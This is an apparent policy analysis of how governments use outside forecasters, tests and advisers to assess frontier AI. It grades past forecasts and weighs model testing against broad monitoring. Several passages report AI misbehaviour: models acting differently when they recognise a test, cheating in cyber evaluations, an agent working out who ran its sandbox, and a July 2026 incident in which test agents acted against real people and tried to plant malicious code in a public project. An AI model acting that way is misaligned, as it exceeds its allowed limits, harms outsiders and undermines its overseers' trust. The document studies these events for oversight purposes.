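Judgments include surveys, forecasts and interviews. Officials can't check an expert's opinion by recalculating it, so they have to consider who answered and what those people stand to gain.

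Reliance on people is the hardest kind to measure, because staff, advisers and panel members may suggest the questions, choose the tests and review the drafts without any of this appearing in a list of references.

### Counting references in five documents

The table covers one central document from each kind of body. A reference counts as an outside group's if its listed authors or publisher include a non-government body whose main work is AI trend data, forecasts or forecasting methods. This includes Epoch AI, METR, Metaculus, the survey group AI Impacts and the rankings company Artificial Analysis, but not universities, AI developers or organizations that only build tests. Each numbered note counts as one reference, even if it repeats an earlier note.

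The EU has not published a technical trends report, so its entry is the Commission's web page on the scientific panel, which lists people rather than references. The parliamentary entry is the House of Lords Library's briefing on loss of control and is based on the main sources in the text.

| Document | References | From outside groups | Main use of outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GO-Science, *Future risks of frontier AI*, 2023 | 189 | 4 (2%) | Judgments |
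| AISI, Frontier AI Trends Report, 2025 | 37 | 9 (24%) | Data and methods |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 assessment, 2026 | 4 | 0 | Tests |
| European Commission, scientific panel page, 2026 | None | None | People |
| House of Lords Library, loss of control briefing, 2026 | Not counted | Not counted | Mostly indirect, through official sources |

The 2% for GO-Science understates its use of forecasts because counting by group name misses work listed under its authors' names. One example is Villalobos and colleagues' study of whether developers will run out of training data, which came from Epoch AI researchers. At least 14 notes, or 7%, refer to surveys, forecasts or trend estimates of AI progress from any source.

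GO-Science named Epoch AI in only one note, which cited its trends page for the point that quantitative forecasting works better when combined with qualitative insight, rather than for a number. It did take numbers from surveys. It reported that surveys from 2011 to 2022 gave dates between 2040 and 2068 for a 50% chance of human-level AI, although it also warned that such surveys can suffer from small samples, poor design and selection bias.

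GO-Science expressed its own judgments using the "probability yardstick", a scale from the government's intelligence profession. "Highly likely" means 80% to 90% and "almost certain" means at least 95%. GO-Science thought it almost certain that frontier models would become more capable over the next few years, as long as developers could get enough data, computing, money and skills.

AISI's 24%, by contrast, probably overstates its reliance on outside groups. AISI needed few references because most of its evidence came from its own tests, and at least 14 of the 37 are to its own work or to studies it helped write. The charts are a better guide. Of the 24 in the body of the report, two use only outside groups' data, one combines METR's method with AISI's scores, and one uses Epoch AI's estimates for its horizontal axis.

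That last chart shows a limit of official access. AISI wanted to know whether models become more persuasive as developers use more computing to train them. It could test the commercial models but didn't know how much computing had gone into them, so it used Epoch AI's estimates. If one estimate were wrong by a factor of three, that model's point would move about half a tenfold step along an axis that covers about four. That could change the slope a little but would probably not hide the trend.

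AISI also used outside data to estimate how far open models trailed closed ones, calculating a lag of about four months from Artificial Analysis's index and up to eight months from METR's tests. It suggested that the estimates differ because developers who are behind may tune their models more heavily for popular tests, or because open models may have more trouble with long tasks. By July 2026 AISI had its own figures for cyber skills, which it called "our first public analysis" of that gap (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). Outside data therefore filled in for about seven months until AISI could publish its own, which seems a sensible way to use it.

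Officials and legislators can also rely on an outside group without knowing it. A Lords Library briefing cited AISI's trends report on what models could do. The report's chart of cyber tasks uses METR's method, so a member who follows the reference to that chart is relying on METR, but a count of the sources named in the briefing would miss METR's role.

### Tests built outside government

Two of the nine capability tests in CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment came from OpenAI, one from Carnegie Mellon University and one from New York University. CAISI developed the other five, but it based four of them on questions from outside competitions or a university's training platform. Only PortBench, a private programming test, was entirely its own. CAISI ran its agent tests on Inspect, software from its British counterpart, AISI.

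OpenAI's tests could favour its own models over other companies' models. The results here show no sign of this, as GPT-5.5 came third out of five on both tests, behind two Anthropic models. But two tests are too few to rule it out.

The only abstract reasoning test in CAISI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro came from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, and it counted for a fifth of the overall score. CAISI noted that a few third parties might have seen the questions.

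In February 2025 the American center signed a research agreement with Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests for governments and businesses. The first result, a chemistry test called DualChem, came out on October 28, 2026. The government chose the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The center and other government specialists helped decide the scope and question categories, and Scale provided the testing expertise (Sehwag, *Introducing DualChem*, 2026). Under this kind of agreement a federal agency can contribute staff and equipment but not money, which suits the center because its budget is small.

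DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis. Experts compiled them, and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them. All of the questions are ambiguous. Sehwag's example was how to synthesize a protein, a process that could produce a useful material or a dangerous one. Earlier tests mostly used openly harmful requests, which are presumably easier for a model to recognize.

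Scale tested about 30 frontier models. On average, they answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best model answered about 67% correctly. The models' ratings of how dangerous a question was often differed from experts' ratings. The models also answered most of the questions that they had themselves flagged as dual-use. The researchers expected more refusals when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

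These results are more informative about safeguards than about how much AI would help an amateur chemist, because a correct answer is only indirect evidence that a novice could use it in a laboratory. AISI's experiments with non-experts measure that help more directly.

Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that Scale had held the questions back because models learn the answers to widely distributed tests. He also said that Scale could easily build similar tests in other subjects, and that the government has to analyze the results and make the policy decisions. This division of labor is reasonable, but whoever writes the questions and decides what counts as a good answer has already done part of the analysis.

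Scale also has ties to the companies whose models it tests. It has sold training data to AI developers, and Meta, which builds frontier models, bought 49% of it in 2025. The center could check Scale's work by writing 100 extra questions that nobody at Scale sees. At a score of about 67%, the standard error on 100 questions is nearly five percentage points, so this check would reveal only a large discrepancy.

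### Staff, advisers and panel members

At least seven of the 60 members of the European Commission's scientific panel have worked at independent groups that test models or study AI governance. They are Michael Chen and Hjalmar Wijk (METR), Marius Hobbhahn and Charlotte Stix (Apollo Research), Markus Anderljung (the Centre for the Governance of AI), Adam Gleave (FAR.AI) and the panel's vice-chair, Nicolas Moës (The Future Society). The Commission publishes members' biographies and declarations of interest.

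Some of the same people have advised several governments. GO-Science thanked Stix, then at Apollo Research, for help with its 2023 paper. Yoshua Bengio was on the expert panel that reviewed the UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), and he now chairs the International AI Safety Report and sits on the EU panel. Paul Christiano, who had founded the research group from which METR grew, also reviewed that paper and joined the American center in 2024 as its head of AI safety.

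One study can also link several official bodies. Hobbhahn and Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu both helped write the paper on training data that GO-Science cited, and Besiroglu later helped write the interim edition of the international report (Privitera, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*).

Official assessments also draw on people from AI developers. Of the 50 experts whom GO-Science thanked by name, seven worked at Google DeepMind and none listed Epoch AI, METR or Metaculus as an employer. AISI's trends report lists more than 60 contributors without affiliations. They include Jade Leung, who came from OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, who came from Google DeepMind.

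Because of this overlap, agreement between British, European and international assessments is weaker evidence than it looks. But few people have tested a frontier model, and a government that excluded everyone with ties to the field would get advisers who know much less about it. Governments should instead disclose the ties, as the Commission does, and keep people out of decisions about their own employers. The EU panel's rules bar employees of AI developers but not employees of evaluation groups. The Commission has hired METR, so panel members with current ties to METR should take no part in judging its work.

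### The case for in-house capacity

Supporters of government testing usually point first to the access officials get. Developers let them test models before release, sometimes with safeguards switched off, and officials with security clearance can compare the results with secret intelligence. However, METR and Apollo Research have also tested unreleased models, and government access is often incomplete, which is why AISI needs Epoch AI's estimates.

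In 2023 GO-Science said that outsiders would find it hard to monitor what models could do because developers knew more about them. It also listed five other obstacles, including the pace of change, poor evaluation tools and disagreement among experts about how to measure progress. Officials would still face those three even if they had full access to every model.

Accountability is a better argument for government assessments. A parliamentary committee can question a minister about a faulty assessment, and voters can replace the government. Outside a nonprofit, only its donors have similar power over it. But a committee can't do much with an assessment it isn't allowed to see, and in practice a nonprofit's work may be easier to check. Anyone can download Epoch AI's data and look for mistakes, whereas AISI withheld the names of the models in its trends report.

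The third premise is that official units offer more continuity than outside groups, but neither can promise it. Permanent staff can repeat the same tests for years, while a nonprofit may change direction or run out of money. RAND, for example, closed its forecasting platform. Official units have not been very stable either. The American center lost two directors in 2026 and stopped publishing its research, and AISI has yet to produce a second edition of its trends report. Published data and methods are a better safeguard because somebody else can take them over.

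### The case for relying on outsiders

How quickly results are published seems to depend more on the task than on who does it. Preparing a new set of expert questions takes much longer than rerunning an existing test. The British and American centers published their joint tests of Kimi K3 one week after its announcement, whereas DualChem took 20 months from agreement to release. Outsiders can publish without waiting for a minister's approval, and they are sometimes faster. The blogger scaling01 estimated how far Kimi K3 lagged just after the announcement, while AISI took about three months to publish its faster cyber doubling time.

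A nonprofit can also pay more than a civil service salary scale usually allows, which matters most for people AI developers are trying to hire. But good researchers will accept less money for interesting work and early access to models. Hogarth (2023) reported that AISI's forerunner had tripled the capacity of its research team within months, giving it a combined 150 years of experience in frontier AI research. It had also signed up 11 partner organizations, so it could both hire researchers and use outsiders. Pay is probably a bigger obstacle for the American center, which has much less money.

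Outside groups also often publish their methods, which lets other people find mistakes and reuse the good ideas. AISI could adopt the time horizon because METR had explained how to calculate it. But once tests are published, developers can train their models on them, deliberately or by accident.

Officials can avoid that by publishing the method and keeping the questions private, as CAISI did with PortBench. Governments can also share methods, as NIST did when it published advice on the statistics of AI testing. In August, RAND researchers applied item response theory, the method behind CAISI's comparisons, to biology tests. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many of the tasks no longer gave useful information, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks thought to matter for real-world risks. A government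 unit could therefore drop the uninformative tasks and spend more on the difficult ones.

The last premise is that outside groups are independent of ministers. A government that has promised growth from AI may not welcome a finding that a popular model is dangerous, but it can't order an outside group such as Epoch AI not to publish one. Such a group may still worry about losing government contracts, early access to developers' models or a donor's support. It has more freedom than a civil servant only if it could keep working after losing any one of these.

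On balance, governments and outside groups should divide the work. Governments need their own staff to test unreleased models, keep private test questions and verify what developers tell them. They have less reason to duplicate public data on computing or model releases, which outsiders already collect well. But before officials base a policy on an outside figure, they should be able to recalculate it or find a second estimate that uses a different method. AISI can do this for time horizons but not for the size of commercial models, so it should ask developers for the true figures.

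### Do a few donors have too much influence?

Many of the outside groups depend on the same few donors. Coefficient Giving, which thinks advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, has funded Epoch AI, the Forecasting Research Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Critics worry that groups will produce findings that suit such a donor, and that officials will mistake one donor's priorities for the view of a whole field.

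A donor's funding choices could distort a government's view of AI without anybody changing a result. Suppose a donor pays for ten studies of whether AI can help make weapons and none of whether companies can get it to do routine office work. All ten might be accurate, but a minister who read them would still have a distorted picture of AI. Researchers who share the donor's concerns may also find it easier to get jobs, and some of them later advise governments. Dustin Moskovitz, the main source of Coefficient Giving's money, was an early investor in Anthropic, so the donor's interests are not purely charitable.

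Defenders can reply that people who study a danger usually think it is important, as epidemiologists do with epidemics, and that this alone doesn't make them biased or their measurements wrong. Others can also check much of the work, and some official results, such as AISI's cyber doubling time, broadly agree with it.

Other sources of funding are not obviously better than charities. A developer has a more direct interest in a test result than a charity does, because a high score helps it sell its model. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to build FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, and had access to most of the problems. Epoch AI did not disclose OpenAI's role until December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on the test.

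Donor money is therefore a good reason to look carefully at which questions a group asks, but a weaker reason to reject its numbers. Officials could ask any group whose work they use to name every donor that provides more than a fifth of its income. They could also pay for studies on subjects the donors neglect, since a few small contracts would cost little compared with AISI's budget.

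## How well official assessments have held up

Since 2023, official assessments have mostly got the direction of AI progress right but underestimated its pace, at least in cyber security. At the rate AISI published in December 2025, models would have reached a cyber time horizon of two hours in about September 2027, but they reached it by mid-2026. Most outside forecasters made the same mistake, so governments would probably not have avoided it just by buying more forecasts.

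### Which claims anyone can check

Readers can check a claim if it specifies an outcome and a date. *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, projects how cyber threats will develop up to 2028. Readers will be able to check any specific projection in it in about two years.

A published trend is almost as easy to check. AISI gave a doubling time without a date, but anyone can choose a date and calculate what the trend implies for it. AISI said that its trends report was not a forecast, so a miss would be evidence that the trend is a poor guide to the future, not that AISI was dishonest.

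Scenarios are much harder to grade, even when they look right. In one of GO-Science's 2023 scenarios, evaluators suspect that an advanced model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Two years later, AISI reported that a few models had noticed a test and acted differently. But GO-Science never said how likely this was, and a set of five detailed scenarios will nearly always contain something that comes true.

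Vague assessments are the hardest to check. AISI found little evidence that models replicate themselves or sandbag outside controlled settings, but added that "future models may", which will remain true even if no model ever does. AISI also called it "plausible" that the trend "may" lead to artificial general intelligence "in the coming years", which hedges twice and gives no date. Unsure officials could instead say "20% by the end of 2028", which admits as much doubt and lets others check their judgment later.

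### AISI's cyber trend, carried forward

The starting point is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late September 2025. With AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, it had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes. According to AISI, the eight-month doubling time applied to 80% horizons as well as 50% ones. By mid-2026 AISI put the frontier at roughly two hours under the same limit. The number of doublings between the two is

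$$\log_2\left(\frac{120}{16}\right) \approx 2.9$$

At one doubling every eight months, 2.9 doublings would take about 23 months, until September 2027. Models completed them in about nine months, or roughly one doubling every three months.

The result depends partly on the starting point, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best cyber model of its time. If the best model had a horizon of 32 minutes, the trend would have reached two hours in January 2027, still about six months too late. The two-hour figure is rough, and cheating may account for some of the measured progress.

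In the body of its report, AISI called eight months "an estimated upper bound", so faster progress did not contradict it. But in the executive summary, AISI wrote "doubling roughly every eight months" without that qualification, and a busy official is more likely to read the summary than the full text.

### Seven official claims, graded

| Source | Claim | Events up to December 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
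| GO-Science, 2023 | Frontier models will almost certainly become more capable over the next few years | They did | Right, but easy |
| GO-Science's experts, 2023 | People will make little use of unsafe AI | Many people use systems with breakable safeguards | Probably wrong |
| GO-Science, 2026 | Even if progress slows, AI in 2030 will be substantially more capable than in mid-2026 | Cyber skills rose sharply within months | On track, not yet due |
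| AISI, 2025 | The length of cyber tasks doubles roughly every eight months | It doubled about every three months up to mid-2026 | Too slow |
| AISI, 2025 | Models struggle with cyber attacks that have several stages | A model finished a 32-step attack in April 2026 | Right, but soon out of date |
| AISI, 2025 | Open models trail closed ones by four to eight months | The cyber gap was four to seven months in July 2026 | Held up |
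| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Progress up to 2030 could slow down, continue or speed up | Any outcome would fit | Impossible to grade |

GO-Science's first claim gets an excellent Brier score of 0.0025 or better, because "almost certain" means at least 95% on its scale. But GO-Science deserves little credit for it, since almost anyone following AI in 2023 would have said the same.

The second claim matters more because it influenced which scenarios GO-Science wrote. It rested on the assumption that people would distrust unsafe systems. By the end of 2025, AISI had defeated the safeguards of every system it tested, yet a third of the people it surveyed had used AI for emotional support or companionship in the past year. The experts may have had something worse than weak safeguards in mind, and users may not know how weak the safeguards are. Still, distrust has clearly not stopped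 people from using AI.

The AI Security Institute's (AISI) claim about multi-stage attacks was accurate when it appeared. Less than four months later, according to AISI, Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished the 32-step attack in three of its first ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. A minister who read the report in December needed to know how long the finding was likely to hold, but the report gave no estimate.

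The estimate for open models held up partly by luck. It came from outside data on general ability, while the AI Security Institute's (AISI) own cyber tests had put the 2025 gap at six to ten months. If AISI had published that figure in December, it would probably have been too high by the summer.

Most of the other trends in the December report can't be graded, because AISI has not published comparable results since. For example, another 40-fold rise in the expert time needed to defeat safeguards would have brought it to about 280 hours. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated way to break the best-defended systems, but it gave no new figure for expert time.

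Seven claims are too few to judge official assessments in general. The two that underestimated the pace of progress came from the same institute, covered the same subject and were overtaken by the same few models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than two. The claims were also chosen after it was known which had failed, which could bias the sample. The sample does show that AISI's cyber trend was a poor guide for 2026. It can't show whether officials forecast better or worse than outsiders, because nobody asked both groups the same questions in advance.

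### How outside forecasters did

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months.

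Many of the forecasts came from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which Todd joined in August 2025:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
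| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most, so the typical forecast missed by even more. Todd's explanation for underestimating the pace of progress also fits AISI's error. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a figure about halfway between the old trend and the new one. AISI's eight-month figure was an average that included the slower years.

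Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, and their median answer was about 2054. Experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given a 7% chance of that happening by the end of 2027.

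Some forecasts were accurate, though. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median was also about right on a test of AI research tasks, but it was 13 points too low on simple computer use and 20 points too low on the hacking test Cybench. Forecasters thus had trouble with cyber a year before AISI did. Most forecasters in Todd's comparison also correctly predicted that AI would not yet have had large effects on GDP or employment.

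Todd calls *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, one of the most accurate predictions. Events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described. Among its errors, it predicted that the largest AI company would have annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic had about $65 billion. Readers can find such errors because *AI 2027* gives dates and numbers, which GO-Science could also do.

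The longest record comes from a tournament that began in 2022, with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, that have known answers. These are the probabilities that each group gave to the AI results that actually happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
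| Score reached on MMLU, a broad knowledge test | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If each answer is treated as a yes-or-no forecast, the superforecasters' average Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. Both are far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

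Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology, so they were not pessimistic about innovation in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts.

Individual forecasters did no better than a simple formula that extended the current trend, and the groups' median forecasts were not clearly better either. Officials who can't afford a panel should therefore at least extend the trends in their own charts, though AISI's case shows that the result depends heavily on where the trend line starts. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no link between accuracy on short-term questions and beliefs about catastrophic risk by 2100, so governments can't settle disagreements about that risk by checking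 whose short-term forecasts were right.

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of AI forecasting, uses Brier scores adjusted for question difficulty. The best model's score improved by 0.015 in the year to October 2025, but superforecasters were still ahead by 0.017. At that pace, the models needed about 14 more months to catch up. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that they would draw level in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

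AI models had probably matched superforecasters by July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. That was about four months before the institute's central estimate but well inside its forecast interval. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputes the comparison in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026), because the superforecasters answered their questions once, in mid-2024 and under time pressure, while the models now answer different ones. This is a fair objection about who forecasts better, but the institute had published a date and a range, which at least makes clear what is in dispute.

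### Did officials see the surprises of 2026 coming?

AISI only partly foresaw the jump in cyber skills in April 2026, and it did not tell the public in time about what it had foreseen. It published its February estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time only in May, after Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had appeared.

The earlier arithmetic shows roughly how much the delay mattered. Starting from 16 minutes in September 2025, the eight-month doubling rate gives a horizon of about 35 minutes by mid-2026, and the February rate gives about an hour. The actual horizon was about two hours. Measured in doublings, publishing in February would have removed a little under half of the error, and nobody at AISI appears to have foreseen the rest. With a higher starting point, the delay would account for more of the error.

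AISI says it tracks cyber progress to help governments prepare, so ministers may have seen the February estimate at once. But because AISI did not publish it then, hospitals and banks had to plan with the old estimate.

The Five Eyes cyber agencies, from the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly warned on June 22 that frontier AI would pose a greater risk than expected and that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years", according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). This is close to an official admission that earlier expectations were too low. The warning that attackers could use powerful models within months was also late. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reported the previous autumn on a large espionage campaign run almost entirely by AI.

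Officials were worse at anticipating that agents would act outside their instructions during tests. AISI's forerunner had correctly expected in May 2024 that developers would turn to agents, but the chapter on loss of control in the December 2025 report concentrated on self-replication and sandbagging. In the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, the danger came instead from agents finding new vulnerabilities by themselves. According to a House of Lords Library briefing for members that January, experts agreed that current systems could not undermine human control. The break-in involved later models, so it doesn't prove the briefing wrong, but members who relied on the briefing in July would have been badly prepared.

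In this case it is harder to tell whether officials failed to foresee the problem or foresaw it and did not publish. AISI disclosed in July that it had found cheating, a milder form of the same problem, in all of its cyber evaluations, but it has not said publicly when staff first noticed. The incident also began in OpenAI's own experiments, which AISI's testing agreements don't let it observe. Officials could have imagined such an escape without that access, but they could hardly have measured how likely it was.

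AISI clearly failed to foresee how long Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, would last. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13 and published the results quickly, on December 1, but its chief executive admitted that his team had expected the range to last much longer. The NCSC, which had reviewed the range's design, responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

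OpenAI gave a public clue in August, when it said that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber ability in its forthcoming Astra model. A model can reach that level by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal, which is close to what Zero Energy tests. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated one level lower, failed every attempt at Zero Energy.

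The range took five months to build. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of task that models can complete would have doubled in that time, so the designers had to forecast what models that did not yet exist would be able to do. AISI has published no estimate, made before the first run, of how long the range would last, so outsiders can't tell whether its staff gave an early success a 30% chance or a 3% chance.

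## Model testing or broad monitoring: what the units should put first

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run. The same staff could have spent those months finding out how British firms use AI, or what developers' agents do before anyone outside the company sees them. Units like AISI should probably still put testing first in cyber security and biology. But the next people they hire should monitor what happens inside developers' laboratories, because public data and tests of finished models mostly miss it.

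### What the choice is

Model testing requires access to a model and shows what that model can do under stated conditions. Broad monitoring tracks how AI is developing and affecting the world, including computing power, investment, use, incidents, effects on jobs, and how much AI research AI systems do. It relies mostly on company data, surveys and public records, and many of its results are not about any particular model.

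A trend line built from test results counts as testing here, because the same people produce it with the same access. Hardly anyone wants a unit to do only testing or only broad monitoring, so the practical question is which should get the next member of staff. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports that public bodies' AI safety teams grow more slowly than private AI research. A unit therefore can't put off the choice until it is big enough to do everything.

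### How the British and American centers have chosen

When Peter Kyle renamed AISI in February 2025, he also narrowed its remit. The UK government said in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle argued that the institute's staff were scientists, not politicians, and that most people would expect them to study the most serious risks. The Independent reported in *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, was "deeply concerned" and said it was unclear who would now deal with bias.

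Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) told the Commons science committee that his department was handling bias through a program to develop remedies and through its work on AI assurance. He did not say that either would measure how biased new models are, so Birtwistle's point was reasonable. Kyle's department has since been broken up, which makes it even harder to tell who is responsible.

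But the change was smaller than it sounded. AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, published that May, listed six risk areas, of which only societal resilience was new for 2025. The other five were cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems and human influence. The work on societal resilience consisted largely of monitoring. AISI planned to track how businesses and individuals use AI, and to look for dangers such as overreliance or unstable markets. It said it prioritized risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that the most advanced AI makes worse, and that a government-backed body is well placed to reduce.

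By that summer AISI had a team for this work. According to AISI's *Navigating the uncharted*, the team started with harms it thought it could track: dependence on AI in critical systems, emotional dependence, fraud, and financial instability. Within about six months, then, AISI had dropped two subjects and taken up broad monitoring, so "narrower" describes only the first change.

AISI's published work still leans heavily toward testing. Of the 32 posts listed on its blog from February to July 2026, only two were mainly about how people use AI or how it affects their work. One was a pilot study of productivity in common office tasks, run with the government's new Future of Work Unit. The other analyzed 177,000 tools for AI agents to see what the agents do. Blog posts are a poor guide to staff time, and some monitoring results may go straight to ministers, but the imbalance is large.

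The American center's focus on "demonstrable risks" favors testing, because a test can show that a model writes working attacks but not that it will disrupt the labor market. The center also has a duty to follow foreign AI and international competition, which is a form of broad monitoring, but its aim is to find out who is ahead rather than what harm AI is doing.

### Why testing might come first

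Governments know things about attackers that outside groups don't. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that working out how a model's skill could lead to real harm often takes highly sensitive information about methods and the people who might use them. A state tester can combine that information with early access to a model, which outside groups such as METR and Apollo Research normally can't do.

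This advantage is probably greatest in biology and chemistry, where AISI keeps even its research plans private. It is smaller for cyber ranges, because a good security company could build a simulated office network. Lyptus Research, which is outside government, found a similar cyber trend.

Testing can also lead to fixes. AI minister Kanishka Narayan said the government works with developers to "find vulnerabilities and fix them before they are widely used", Computer Weekly reported. For example, AISI tested early versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help. Safeguards against biological misuse got harder to defeat in 2025, though outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement AISI caused.

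The developer decides whether to fix anything. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that AISI is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists the lack of a power to stop a release among ten gaps in British policy.

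Testers also need enough time. In 2024 AISI described three levels of testing. A light, automated round takes one to two weeks, including checks and reporting. If it turns up something worrying, staff spend another one to two weeks on manual work. The deepest tests, which involve specialists and sometimes human volunteers, take several more weeks. If "several" means four, the whole sequence takes six to eight weeks. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. To finish all three levels before a release on that timetable, AISI would have had to start almost as soon as Anthropic's own staff began using the model.

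The remaining argument is that governments needn't monitor broadly because others already do. It holds for some subjects much better than for others:

| Subject | Who follows it already | Is that enough for a government? |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Epoch AI | Mostly, if officials check the figures for commercial models |
| Investment | Companies and financial analysts | Yes |
| Use | Developers, survey firms and AISI | Partly, since developers have the best data |
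| Effects on jobs | Statistics agencies and workforce data firms | Mostly, but with a delay |
| Incidents | Developers, if they notice | No |
| AI's part in AI research | Developers | No |

Developers have nearly all the evidence about incidents and AI's role in AI research, and no outside group can make them hand it over.

### The July 2026 incident

Realistic tests can endanger people who never agreed to take part. On July 28, 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a cyber evaluation. They stopped all the runs within about an hour, but the behavior had begun on July 25. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) disclosed that in 10 of 122 runs, agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human maintainer refused it. AISI found no resulting harm, but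 said that several cases had come close and that avoiding harm had depended on human vigilance.

Nine of the ten runs came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, which made 43 runs in total. The tenth came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, out of 35 runs, and the other five models had none out of 44. The 21% for Mythos 5 shouldn't be read as a general rate, because a setup error made the task look impossible by permitted means in some runs. The runs also weren't independent, because later agents reused material that an earlier one had left online.

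AISI's own choices contributed. Staff had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, both common practices, and did not monitor the runs live. The institute admitted that it had accepted this risk with earlier models and had not reconsidered it quickly enough. It had some warning, because in April it had reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes (sealed-off test environments) had worked out which organization was running the test.

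AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations for about nine weeks. It tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests, and by October 1 it could resume most evaluation work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI notified GitHub, where much of the activity took place, and other affected parties, and said that METR would review the case independently. Staff also began searching close to four million messages in old test records for similar behavior, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. On October 23 AISI (2026) published a further investigation of why Mythos 5 had acted beyond its limits.

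The new controls may make results harder to compare with earlier ones. If an agent can no longer download tools freely, it may score lower than an equally able agent did in June. AISI would have to rerun some older models under the new rules to keep its trend lines consistent.

The incident is evidence on both sides of the choice between testing and monitoring. Surveys of AI use don't put strangers at risk, so testers ought to justify each risky condition, as AISI now says it will do for internet access. But the same test gave governments some of their clearest evidence of how capable agents behave on hard tasks when nobody is watching, which monitoring public data would not have produced.

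### Why breadth might come first

Critics of testing are partly right that officials only find dangers they have thought to look for. In 2025 AISI wanted more research on how developers could lose control of AI in their own laboratories, so it had foreseen the general problem. But the tests it reported that year did not cover agents attacking outsiders while trying to finish a task, as happened in summer 2026.

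Broad monitoring didn't predict this either. AISI discovered it during a test meant to measure something else, when somebody noticed odd network traffic and then read what the agents had done. A unit can therefore catch more unexpected behavior in its tests by paying people to read the records of runs as well as count the successes.

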